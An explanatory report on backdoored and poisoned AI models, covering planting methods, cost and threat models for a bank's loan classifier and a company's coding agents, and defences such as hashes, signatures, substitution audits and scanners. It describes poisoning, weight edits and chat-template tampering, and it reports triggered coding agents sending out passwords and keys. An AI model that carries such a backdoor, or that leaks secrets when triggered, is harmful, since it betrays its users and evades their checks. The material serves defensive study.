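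The backdoors often survived further training. Even after the longest course of reinforcement learning (training by reward), models that had learned to reason in writing about their hidden goal before answering wrote vulnerable code 17 per cent of the time without the trigger and 51 per cent with it. In models without this written reasoning, the trigger raised the rate only from 19 to 33 per cent. The researchers also tested a simpler backdoor, which made a model print a hostile sentence. They searched for ordinary prompts that produced the same behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The model stopped printing the sentence on those prompts but still printed it when given the real trigger. A tester who saw only prompts without the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked.

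Retraining does seem to have worked in the 250-document study, which used examples that showed the model how to ignore the trigger. According to Briefly, 50 to 100 of these examples made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 practically removed it. But whoever wrote them had to know what the trigger was. To retrain Snoogle's classifier the same way, the bank would have to know which digits to put in the examples, and if it knew them, it would have little need to retrain.

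### Fine-tuning for less than a hundred dollars

Fine-tuning gives an attacker far more control than web text does, because the attacker picks all the new examples and can test the result before passing it on. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tried it on an open-weight model. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes Paxton-Fear's account of starting with a harmless change to how the model formats names in JavaScript. The model adopted the new style even when the prompt told it to use the old one.

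Paxton-Fear then planted a backdoor. Digital Trends reports that ten training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published a fuller account of a similar experiment, *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The company put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by poisoning 125 of 625 training examples. It then ran the model inside a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files and execute commands. The model handed over the project's passwords and keys in all 50 tests with the trigger phrase, and chose the right action in all 50 tests without it. That training run cost about $8, and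 the company's whole project cost less than $50.

By the rule of three, a model that passes fifty clean tests could still go wrong on up to 6 per cent of ordinary requests. ProjectDiscovery's work on a smaller model shows how few poisoned examples are needed. With 15 out of 1,500, the trigger worked between 75 and 98 per cent of the time in three separate runs, and accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99 to 100 per cent.

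A trigger can also be the context of a task, rather than an odd phrase that an engineer might spot in a log. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models with one small round of fine-tuning each. The trigger was the software project the model was working on, which the model recognised from many small cues. Such triggers are harder to train, but they can't be found by searching the input for suspicious words.

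At these prices, anyone can afford the attack. Getting people to use the altered copy is harder, but some users are already willing to run altered models. ProjectDiscovery points to the demand for "abliterated" models, which are copies of popular models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. People who download one know that a stranger has changed the weights.

### Editing or repackaging a finished file

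An attacker who can write to a model's stored file can tamper with the model without retraining it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, in which the researchers changed fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. They chose neurons that almost never become active, so ordinary answers stayed the same. They set these neurons to respond to a trigger, such as a change of date, by making the model issue the attacker's command.

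Lazarus requires access to where the weights are stored, which an intruder could get through a hacked account or a compromised development system. A model trained in-house is therefore exposed too, and the bank would still have to protect the weights file if it dismissed Snoogle and built its own classifier.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a table of stored values, a component that has only recently appeared in large open-weight models. The model looks up values according to the words in the input, and gates control how much of each value enters the rest of the calculation. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they altered only the 32.8 million weights that process and admit the stored values, or 0.019 per cent of the model's 176 billion.

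They tested the model on two sets of dangerous requests that it ought to refuse. With the trigger, it gave harmful answers to 47.8 per cent of the requests in one set and 64.0 per cent in the other. Without the trigger, the figures were 0.9 per cent and zero, about the same as for the original model. The altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A backdoor that works half the time is unreliable for a single attempt, but many attackers can try again.

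Someone who repackages a model can change its behavior without changing its weights. A language model's file usually comes with a chat template, a short piece of code that formats the user's message before the model reads it. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes altered templates that add hidden instructions whenever the message contains a trigger phrase. The company first showed this on one model, then extended the work to 18 models with researchers from Fujitsu. Test questions don't contain the phrase, so the model keeps its original score, and an inspection of the weights alone would miss the change.

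Some people who repackage a model damage it unintentionally. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken its safeguards while its performance on tasks stays the same. Somebody may also substitute a different model without the user noticing. Hinds and Kammel's *Silent Injection* examined 1,668 open-source projects that use a popular library for loading models, and found that 99 per cent load them in a way that would allow this.

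### What attackers are known to have done

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far in this section on their own copies of models. Real attackers have used models to lure victims, but in the confirmed cases they tampered with the software around the model. In spring 2026, someone copied the download page of an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text and added a script that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page topped the trending list of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy.

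In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP infected software packages published by the French developer Mistral AI with a program that steals passwords and access keys. Xakep.ru's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026) reports that the group then offered to sell about 450 of the company's internal code repositories, including code for training models, for $25,000. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised some packages but said that its main repositories were unaffected. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone altered a model, but an intruder who reaches a developer's internal systems has much of the access needed for an attack like Lazarus.

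Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a rough count from a study by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. That figure doesn't include backdoors in weights.

Some models' weights have raised suspicion. In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five coding models, telling them in some trials that the user worked for the American government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws in those trials. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, about 130 per cent. But the model with the fewest flaws overall, Kimi K2.5, was also Chinese, and Booz Allen said its evidence did not establish backdoors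 or deliberate insertion.

The testing company Hirundo found a smaller effect in Qwen3-Coder. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor were vulnerable, against 59 per cent for a Chinese customer. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) gives this relative difference as 19 per cent. The difference disappeared after Hirundo adjusted the model.

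In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing during a security exercise. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express article *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought it more likely that the model had learned to do this in training, where saving files to Alibaba's servers may have been routine.

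An accident is a reasonable explanation for all three findings. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" Trojans, shortcuts that an attacker can exploit just like a planted trigger. An American contractor who receives the weaker code is worse off whether or not anyone intended it, so a threat model should include unintended harm.

None of these incidents is a confirmed weight backdoor in a deployed model. Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus. Fogel and colleagues say they set out to show that such a backdoor can exist. They don't estimate how common it is, and nobody has a reliable figure. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a dormant backdoor causes no incident to report, and Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the tools to detect one reliably don't yet exist.

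Another reason to think weight backdoors are still rare is that thieves have faster methods. A thief who can persuade people to run a script gets their passwords the same day, without waiting for a trigger. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, accepts that Lazarus warrants preparation but says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Speed matters less to a patient attacker with one valuable target, such as a government that wants a way into a particular company's products.

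### A threat model for the bank

The bank's main suspect is Snoogle, or a single Snoogle employee who can change the training code. The attacker tampers with the classifier during training, knowing what an application contains and how the bank will test the classifier. The aim is to sell approvals for loans that an untampered classifier would refuse. If a thousand customers each borrow 20,000 this way and half of them default, the bank loses up to ten million but sees only a somewhat worse year for bad loans in its records.

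Borrowers could also tamper with the model, since their past loans become the training data. A group of them could take out many small loans for amounts with the same unusual ending and repay every one. Even an honest trainer might then produce a classifier that treats the ending as a sign of a good customer. This takes patience and costs the group interest, and the effect is less certain than anything Snoogle could build in. But the group needs no access to the model, and replacing Snoogle would not prevent the tampering.

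Finally, anyone who can write to the classifier's file after delivery, including the bank's own staff, could tamper with it. The bank can rule out poisoned web text and altered chat templates, because a classifier trained only on loan records uses neither.

### A threat model for the software company

More people could have tampered with the company's model, because more people have handled it and more can access it. The easiest attack is for a stranger to fine-tune a popular coding model and upload it under an official-looking name or as an improved version. The attacker needs to know little about the company. A trigger that many programming projects share, or a date, would affect many users at once.

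A more selective attacker might choose the company's product as the trigger, as in AISLE's experiment, so that the model writes sound code for everyone else. The original developer could do this, perhaps under government pressure, and so could an intruder in the developer's systems. People who plant text on the web are less likely to do it, because they can't control or check the result.

A tampered model that only suggests code can introduce a security hole that a reviewer misses and the company ships to its customers. A model running as an agent can also issue a command that immediately sends out passwords or source code, using whatever permissions the engineer gave it. Running the model in-house doesn't prevent this. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this precaution guards against threats from the network, but the agent is already inside and has access to the tools.

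If the company can establish that its file is identical to the one the developer released, it can rule out a stranger having altered the copy. Tampering could still have come from the developer, the training data or anyone who got into the developer's systems before the release.

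## Checking which model you have and where it came from

The software company can check in a few minutes, without running the model, whether its copy matches the developer's release. It should do this before anyone loads the file. F5 Labs researchers, cited by Help Net Security, note that developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when opened.

### Comparing hashes

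A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed the function so that nobody could feasibly make two files with the same hash.

The company computes the hash of its copy and compares it with the hash the developer published. If the two match, the files are identical. That rules out a damaged download, the wrong version, and any alteration made after the developer computed the hash, even one as small as Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten neurons.

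However, the published hash has to be right, and someone who can replace the file on a download page can usually replace the hash next to it. The company should get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website. Even a well-known host can be hacked. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions that OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, though it doesn't report any change to model files.

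If the bank holds the classifier's file, it can record the file's hash on delivery, store the hash where the people who manage the file can't change it, and check the file against that hash each time the classifier starts. This would reveal whether an employee had edited the weights since delivery.

### Verifying a signature

With hashes alone, the company needs a trustworthy hash for every new file. Digital signatures reduce this to one trustworthy key per developer. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The developer uses the private key to turn a file's hash into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

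A language model usually comes as several files, and an attacker may alter one that doesn't contain weights, as Pillar Security did with chat templates. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that covers the whole package. The developer lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

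The user must also check who signed the model, because the standard accepts certificates that people issue to themselves, so a stranger can put a valid signature on a tampered model. IBM tells users of its Granite models to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, and then to verify that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address. Sigstore, a free signing service that the standard supports, also records each signing in a public log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a signature against this log. A developer can also watch the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name.

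NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but many models on public sites have no signature. A developer's signature also doesn't cover a copy that someone else has compressed or fine-tuned, because the weights are different. If the company needs a smaller version to fit its machines, it can download the signed original and compress it itself.

### Why provenance comes before behaviour

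In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a paper on open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", starting with a cryptographic signature, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

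The company should compare its model's hash with the original's, because a backdoored copy can pass every test that the original passes but will have a different hash. It should also record the hash of any model it tests, since test results are of little use unless the company knows which file they describe.

After checking a model's identity and origin, users still need to test its behaviour. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes it as a set of tools for assessing and reducing models' security risks.

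### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Snoogle can sign its backdoored classifier, and the signature will be valid. An honest developer can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data or edited its weights before the release. Anyone who steals a developer's private key can also sign files in that developer's name.

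Signatures make tampering riskier for the person who does it. Google (2023) argued that a tampered model will either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. If the bank later discovers the backdoor, Snoogle can't easily deny that it supplied that exact file. This should deter a firm with a reputation to protect, but not an attacker who signs under a throwaway name. Google also acknowledged that users can't answer every question about a model from its signature, and proposed adding a signed record of how the developer built it.

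### Reading the maker's records

A bill of materials is a list of what went into a model. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest that it include the base model, later fine-tuning and merges, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or graded answers, and anyone who can still update the model after release. The software company can use this list to trace its model's history. If its coding model is a compressed copy of a fine-tuned version of a published base model, three parties have handled the weights, and the company should look for a signature from each. A missing signature shows where someone could have made unrecorded changes.

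Earlier stages matter because a backdoor can survive later training. Chang and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor passed from one model to another that learned from its outputs. The list also helps when someone finds a backdoor in a base model. Cisco notes that companies then need to know which later models to review, and that an inventory sorted by publisher may miss some.

The list may be false or incomplete, though. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic verification of it. A signature shows who wrote the list, which is useful in a dispute, but not whether the list is accurate.

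The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including free open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content used for training. Most large language models fall into this category. In the European Commission's template, developers report the broad size and types of the data, the names of large public datasets, and whether they used licensed data, customers' data or text from other models. For scraped websites, they normally list the top tenth of domains by amount of content. They must also describe how they respected copyright and removed illegal material.

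The software company could learn from such a summary that its model's training data included a large public code collection, and roughly when the developer gathered it, but not which files the developer took or who wrote them. If someone planted 250 poisoned pages on a small website, that site would probably be among the nine-tenths of domains that the summary leaves out. If the pages were on a large code-sharing site, the summary would show only the site's name. The summary doesn't include the training data itself, so an outsider can't search the data for triggers.

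The bank gets no public summary, because a loan classifier isn't a general-purpose model. The Act does require documentation of training data and methods for high-risk systems, as Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* notes, and systems that score individuals' credit are high-risk. That documentation is mainly for regulators, so the bank's contract with Snoogle should give the bank its own right to the training records.

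### Testing ancestry when records are missing

A model's weights contain evidence of whether it was derived from another model. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same architecture. The weights of a fine-tuned copy, however, stay close to those of the original model. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program released in 2026, uses this difference to estimate whether two language models have a common origin.

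The program first compares the models' architecture and settings. If these don't settle it, the program computes five measures from the weights. One is the correlation between individual weights, which is near zero for models trained separately. Another compares the distances between the numbers that represent different words, which fine-tuning hardly changes. The program combines the five into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a match.

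Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. It classified 96.4 per cent of the pairs correctly, missing three relationships and reporting one false match. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from twelve layers to four.

These figures come from comparing two models at a time. The program can also compare one model with a database of about 150 base models, which creates more chances for a false match. One false match among some 56 unrelated pairs is a rate of about 1.8 per cent, and at that rate a search of the whole database would produce two or three false matches. The true rate may be lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs. But the test pairs came from ordinary development, and the program might miss more related models when someone tries to hide a model's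 ancestry.

Chang and colleagues tried the method on models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. NVIDIA built some of these from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models and some from its own models. They also used a method from the company VAIL that compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

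| Origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the groups in the order that NVIDIA's records imply, but the evidence is much weaker for a single model. Measured by behaviour, models known to descend from Qwen had Qwen shares of 0 to 54 per cent. NVIDIA's own models also behaved more like Qwen than the average model in the catalogue did, possibly because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some training data. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent.

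For the software company, a match can expose a false claim that a model was trained from scratch, or identify a base model that the download page doesn't mention. It can't show that nobody tampered with the copy, because the program is meant to recognise a model after fine-tuning and will also do so when the fine-tuning planted a backdoor.

### A gate for new models

A company with hundreds of engineers can't rely on each of them to make these checks. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model must pass before it enters the company's systems. The gate checks for attestations, which are signed statements tied to the hash of a particular file, so nobody can reuse them for a different model.

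Some of the statements describe how the developer trained the model, including which data and code they used, with which settings, on what equipment and when. Others describe the release, including the file format, whether the package contains its own code, the results of security scans, and what access to files and networks the model needs. The gate checks the signatures, scans the package, and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model.

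In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the company then loads the model on an isolated machine and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no results, so nobody yet knows how often such a gate would quarantine harmless models. Because few developers publish signed training records, a strict gate might quarantine most of the models engineers want to use. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could pass. The gate can verify who made a statement about training, but confirming that the statement is true requires a proof about the training itself.

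### Models behind a service

The bank may receive only the decisions of Snoogle's classifier, not the classifier itself. The software company might also rent a model, and then it would have no file to hash. The provider could save money by using a cheaper model for some or all requests.

If the provider swaps the model completely, a few well-chosen questions may reveal it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method called LLMmap that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95 per cent accuracy. A more general method, model equality testing, compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy. Let k(x, y) measure how similar two answers are, for instance by how many positions contain the same character. The test estimates

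D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, and E stands for the average. If both sources are the same model, answers are as similar across the sources as within them, and D² is zero.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the provider uses another model for a share ρ of requests, D² is only ρ² times its value for a complete swap, so replacing the model for 10 per cent of requests leaves a hundredth of the signal. Honest providers' outputs also differ from the trusted copy's, because providers choose their own randomness settings and may add instructions. A test that allows for these differences can easily miss a substitution.

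Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit for this case. The user sends a few hundred ordinary requests and runs a trusted copy of the promised model to work out how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. For each answer, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is how surprising the fragment of text at position t is, Hₜ is how surprising the model's own choice would be on average, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. The audit adjusts the trusted copy's randomness setting until the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.3 of 200 honest answers would be expected to score that high. Mei and colleagues set the limit between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of request,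 to allow for settings that the adjustment doesn't correct for.

They tested the audit on 26 ordinary, honest services. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for any service and far lower for most. When another model supplied 10 per cent of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Mei and colleagues' adapted version of model equality testing detected nothing under comparable conditions. The audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

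The audit did much worse when the substitute was a close relative of the promised model. In one set-up, it detected the previous release of the same model at most 7 per cent of the time. Users should also repeat an audit before accusing anyone. At the service with the highest false-alarm rate, monthly audits would wrongly flag an honest provider at least once in more than half of all years.

The audit requires the promised model's weights, so the company can use it for an open-weight model but not for one whose weights only the developer holds. It also wouldn't expose a backdoor like Snoogle's, because it uses only ordinary requests. *Referential Security* reports that Will Cai and colleagues tested methods of this kind in cases where the provider is trying to evade detection, and found software-only checks unreliable against subtle substitutions.

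### Proofs and secure chips

A user can get stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then send each answer with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), a full proof takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the answer. For one model with 13 billion weights, a proof took about 15 minutes.

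Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut this to milliseconds by checking a small random part of the calculation. The provider commits to the activation of every neuron, meaning the number that the neuron produced for this query. The user picks a random neuron j in the last layer. The provider reveals its activation aⱼ, the activations aᵢ that feed into it, and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. The user checks that

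aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where φ is a fixed function, then picks one of the neurons that fed into j and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. The provider can't adjust the numbers to suit the path, because it committed to them before the user chose.

If the provider ran a clearly different model, its activations won't fit the promised weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of forging the activations, and none passed the check on any of millions of paths through the network. But if a provider falsifies only one neuron in a layer of N, a check of any one path will miss it with a probability of at least 1 − 1/N. The main layers of the language model they tested have 4,096 neurons, so a tester would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding the false one. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect language models against every kind of cheating.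 The method also reveals some of the weights and activations, which a company selling a secret model may not accept.

In any such scheme, the provider must commit before it knows which answers the user will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* describes an earlier method in which the user asked for evidence only after receiving the answer. A provider could therefore serve customers from a cheap model and run the promised one only when someone asked for evidence.

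Secure hardware offers another kind of evidence. Some processors contain a secret key and can sign a measurement, a hash of the software they are running. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that uses such measurements to protect a developer's weights on a customer's machine. The machine requests a single-use challenge and signs it together with its measurement, so it can't reuse an old reply. A separate server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if everything matches. A customer could use the same kind of measurement to check which model a provider has loaded, if the measurement covers the weights.

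OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 processor and on servers that cloud companies already rent out. However, someone who has extracted the chip's key can produce signatures that look the same as the chip's, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips. This is a particular concern when the suspect is the provider, who may have the machine in its own building.

| Method | Cost | What it can establish | Main weakness |
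|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | Under 16 cents and a few minutes of computing for 200 requests | A noticeable share of answers came from another model | Misses close relatives of the promised model |
| Full cryptographic proof | 1,000 to 10,000 times the computing for the answer | The committed model produced this answer | Too slow for everyday use |
| Random-path proof | Milliseconds per answer | The answer didn't come from a clearly different model | Can miss small, targeted changes |
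| Secure hardware | Processors with this feature | The machine is running the measured software | Stolen keys and physical attacks |

A backdoored classifier will pass every check in the table if Snoogle commits to it and runs it faithfully. The bank would know only that the model making today's decisions is the one Snoogle committed to. The checks would still prevent Snoogle from showing auditors a clean classifier while using a backdoored one for customers.

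A rented model can also change without the provider deceiving anyone. *Referential Security* describes services whose settings drift while the model's name stays the same and the provider considers it the same model. The software company's test results from March may no longer apply to the service it uses in June. The company can rerun a fixed set of tasks every week, which should reveal a large change in ordinary behaviour.

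## Scanning the weights for a backdoor

A user can't learn from a file's signature or history what the weights will do on untested inputs, but a user with weight access can run a scanner, a program that looks for signs of a backdoor in a finished model. Most scanners use one of two techniques. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model many times, searching for a small change to the input that forces a particular output.

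### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, but nobody can predict what the change will look like, so the scanner's builder trains an ordinary classifier to recognise it from examples. The builder collects models of the same kind as the suspect model and plants backdoors in some of them. For each layer of each model, the scanner calculates summary figures, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The classifier learns to use these figures to distinguish the backdoored models from the others. To scan a suspect model, the user calculates the same figures and runs the classifier on them. A user who has a trusted copy of the suspect's base model can first subtract its weights from the suspect's, which leaves only the changes made by later training.

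The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves the weights but doesn't change the network's outputs. A scanner that compares weights position by position can therefore end up comparing unrelated neurons. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them.

Reese and colleagues report how sorting affects a scanner's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1. For small digit-reading networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For image models fine-tuned from a common starting point, whose neurons were already lined up, sorting discarded useful information, and the AUC for one type of network fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

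### Trigger inversion

The original trigger-inversion scanner is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It relies on a backdoor making one label easier to produce. Getting a model to label pictures of every kind "speed-limit sign" normally requires changing much of each picture, but in a backdoored model changing a few pixels is enough.

For each label t, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m, which sets how far to replace each pixel, and a pattern Δ to replace the pixels with. It chooses them to minimise

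Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|.

The sum runs over a set of clean images x. The term ℓ is large when the model f doesn't give the altered image the label t, and |m| is the total size of the mask. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The scanner starts from a random mask and pattern and adjusts them step by step, much as training adjusts a model's weights.

The result is one mask size per label, and the scanner checks whether any label's mask is unusually small. It takes the median size, then the median distance from that median (the MAD), and calculates

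anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the masks for nine of them cover 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68 and 70 pixels, while the mask for the tenth covers 9. The median is 60.5 and the MAD is 5, so the tenth label has an index of about 7, and the others are all below 1.3.

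This test can't help the bank, because a loan classifier has only two labels, "approve" and "refuse". The two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so both always have an index of 0.67. The bank could instead compare the mask for "approve" with the one from a classifier it trained itself. But the search looks for a single change that works on every input, and Snoogle's trigger differs from one applicant to the next.

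### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of scanners so far is TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020 and described in a final report in January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion weights.

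In each round, research teams received labelled models to develop their scanners on, then sent the scanners to NIST. NIST ran them on withheld models, using its own machines with no network connection, so the teams couldn't tune a scanner to the test models or look for the backdoors by hand. This makes the results more credible than those of researchers who test a scanner on backdoors they planted themselves.

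Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger. It needs far more computation than weight analysis, which did best on small models when the scanner had reference models to learn from.

A scanner that works well on one set of models may do poorly on another, even when both sets do the same task. One team's weight-analysis scanner had an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors but 0.72 in a third. It scored 0.95 and 0.99 on models trained by trial and error to act in simulated worlds, 0.95 on language-processing models, and 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. In most rounds it scanned all the models in less than an hour. Another team's method scored 0.96 in one object-detection round but was barely better than guessing in a later one, where a rival method reached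 0.93. Reese and colleagues found that techniques moved between domains, such as images and text, often failed until the teams had done substantial work to adapt them.

Detection also became harder as models grew. A large network with a simple task has more weights than it needs, and a backdoor can spread thinly across them. A scanner also has more numbers to analyze in a larger model, so it needs more example models to learn from, but these are expensive to make. The teams had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in the first image round, but only 12 and 11 in the two detection rounds on large language models.

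False alarms were a major problem throughout. If a small patch makes a network misread pictures, the cause may be a backdoor, poor training, or a weakness that almost any network has. Trigger inversion may also report a "natural" Trojan, such as a learned association between cows and grass, in the same way as a planted trigger. The bank would want to know about both, since an applicant could exploit either, but the scan alone wouldn't justify accusing Snoogle.

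A user who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. TrojAI scored each removal attempt by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the fraction of the model's ordinary ability it preserved, so a perfect removal would score 1. In one snapshot of the leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because some of the backdoor may remain after an attempt to remove it.

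They are even more pessimistic about large language models. They say that the number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A short calculation supports the point about inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often has a vocabulary of more than 32,000, which allows more than 10²² possible triggers of just five tokens. Neural Cleanse can search a huge number of possible images by changing pixels gradually, but a search can't change one word gradually into another.

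### Getting a language model to leak its trigger

A scanner from Microsoft avoids most of this search by using the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger, more readily than the clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model makes up a message of its own. It does this under 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, cuts them into short candidate triggers, and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. Apart from corrections for empty and repetitive answers, the score for a candidate x is

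L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x).

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A low score is suspicious. A is how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question, measured by the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which drops when a backdoor takes over. D is the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its ordinary answer, which also drops. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

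Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a hostile sentence, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the hostile-sentence test, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

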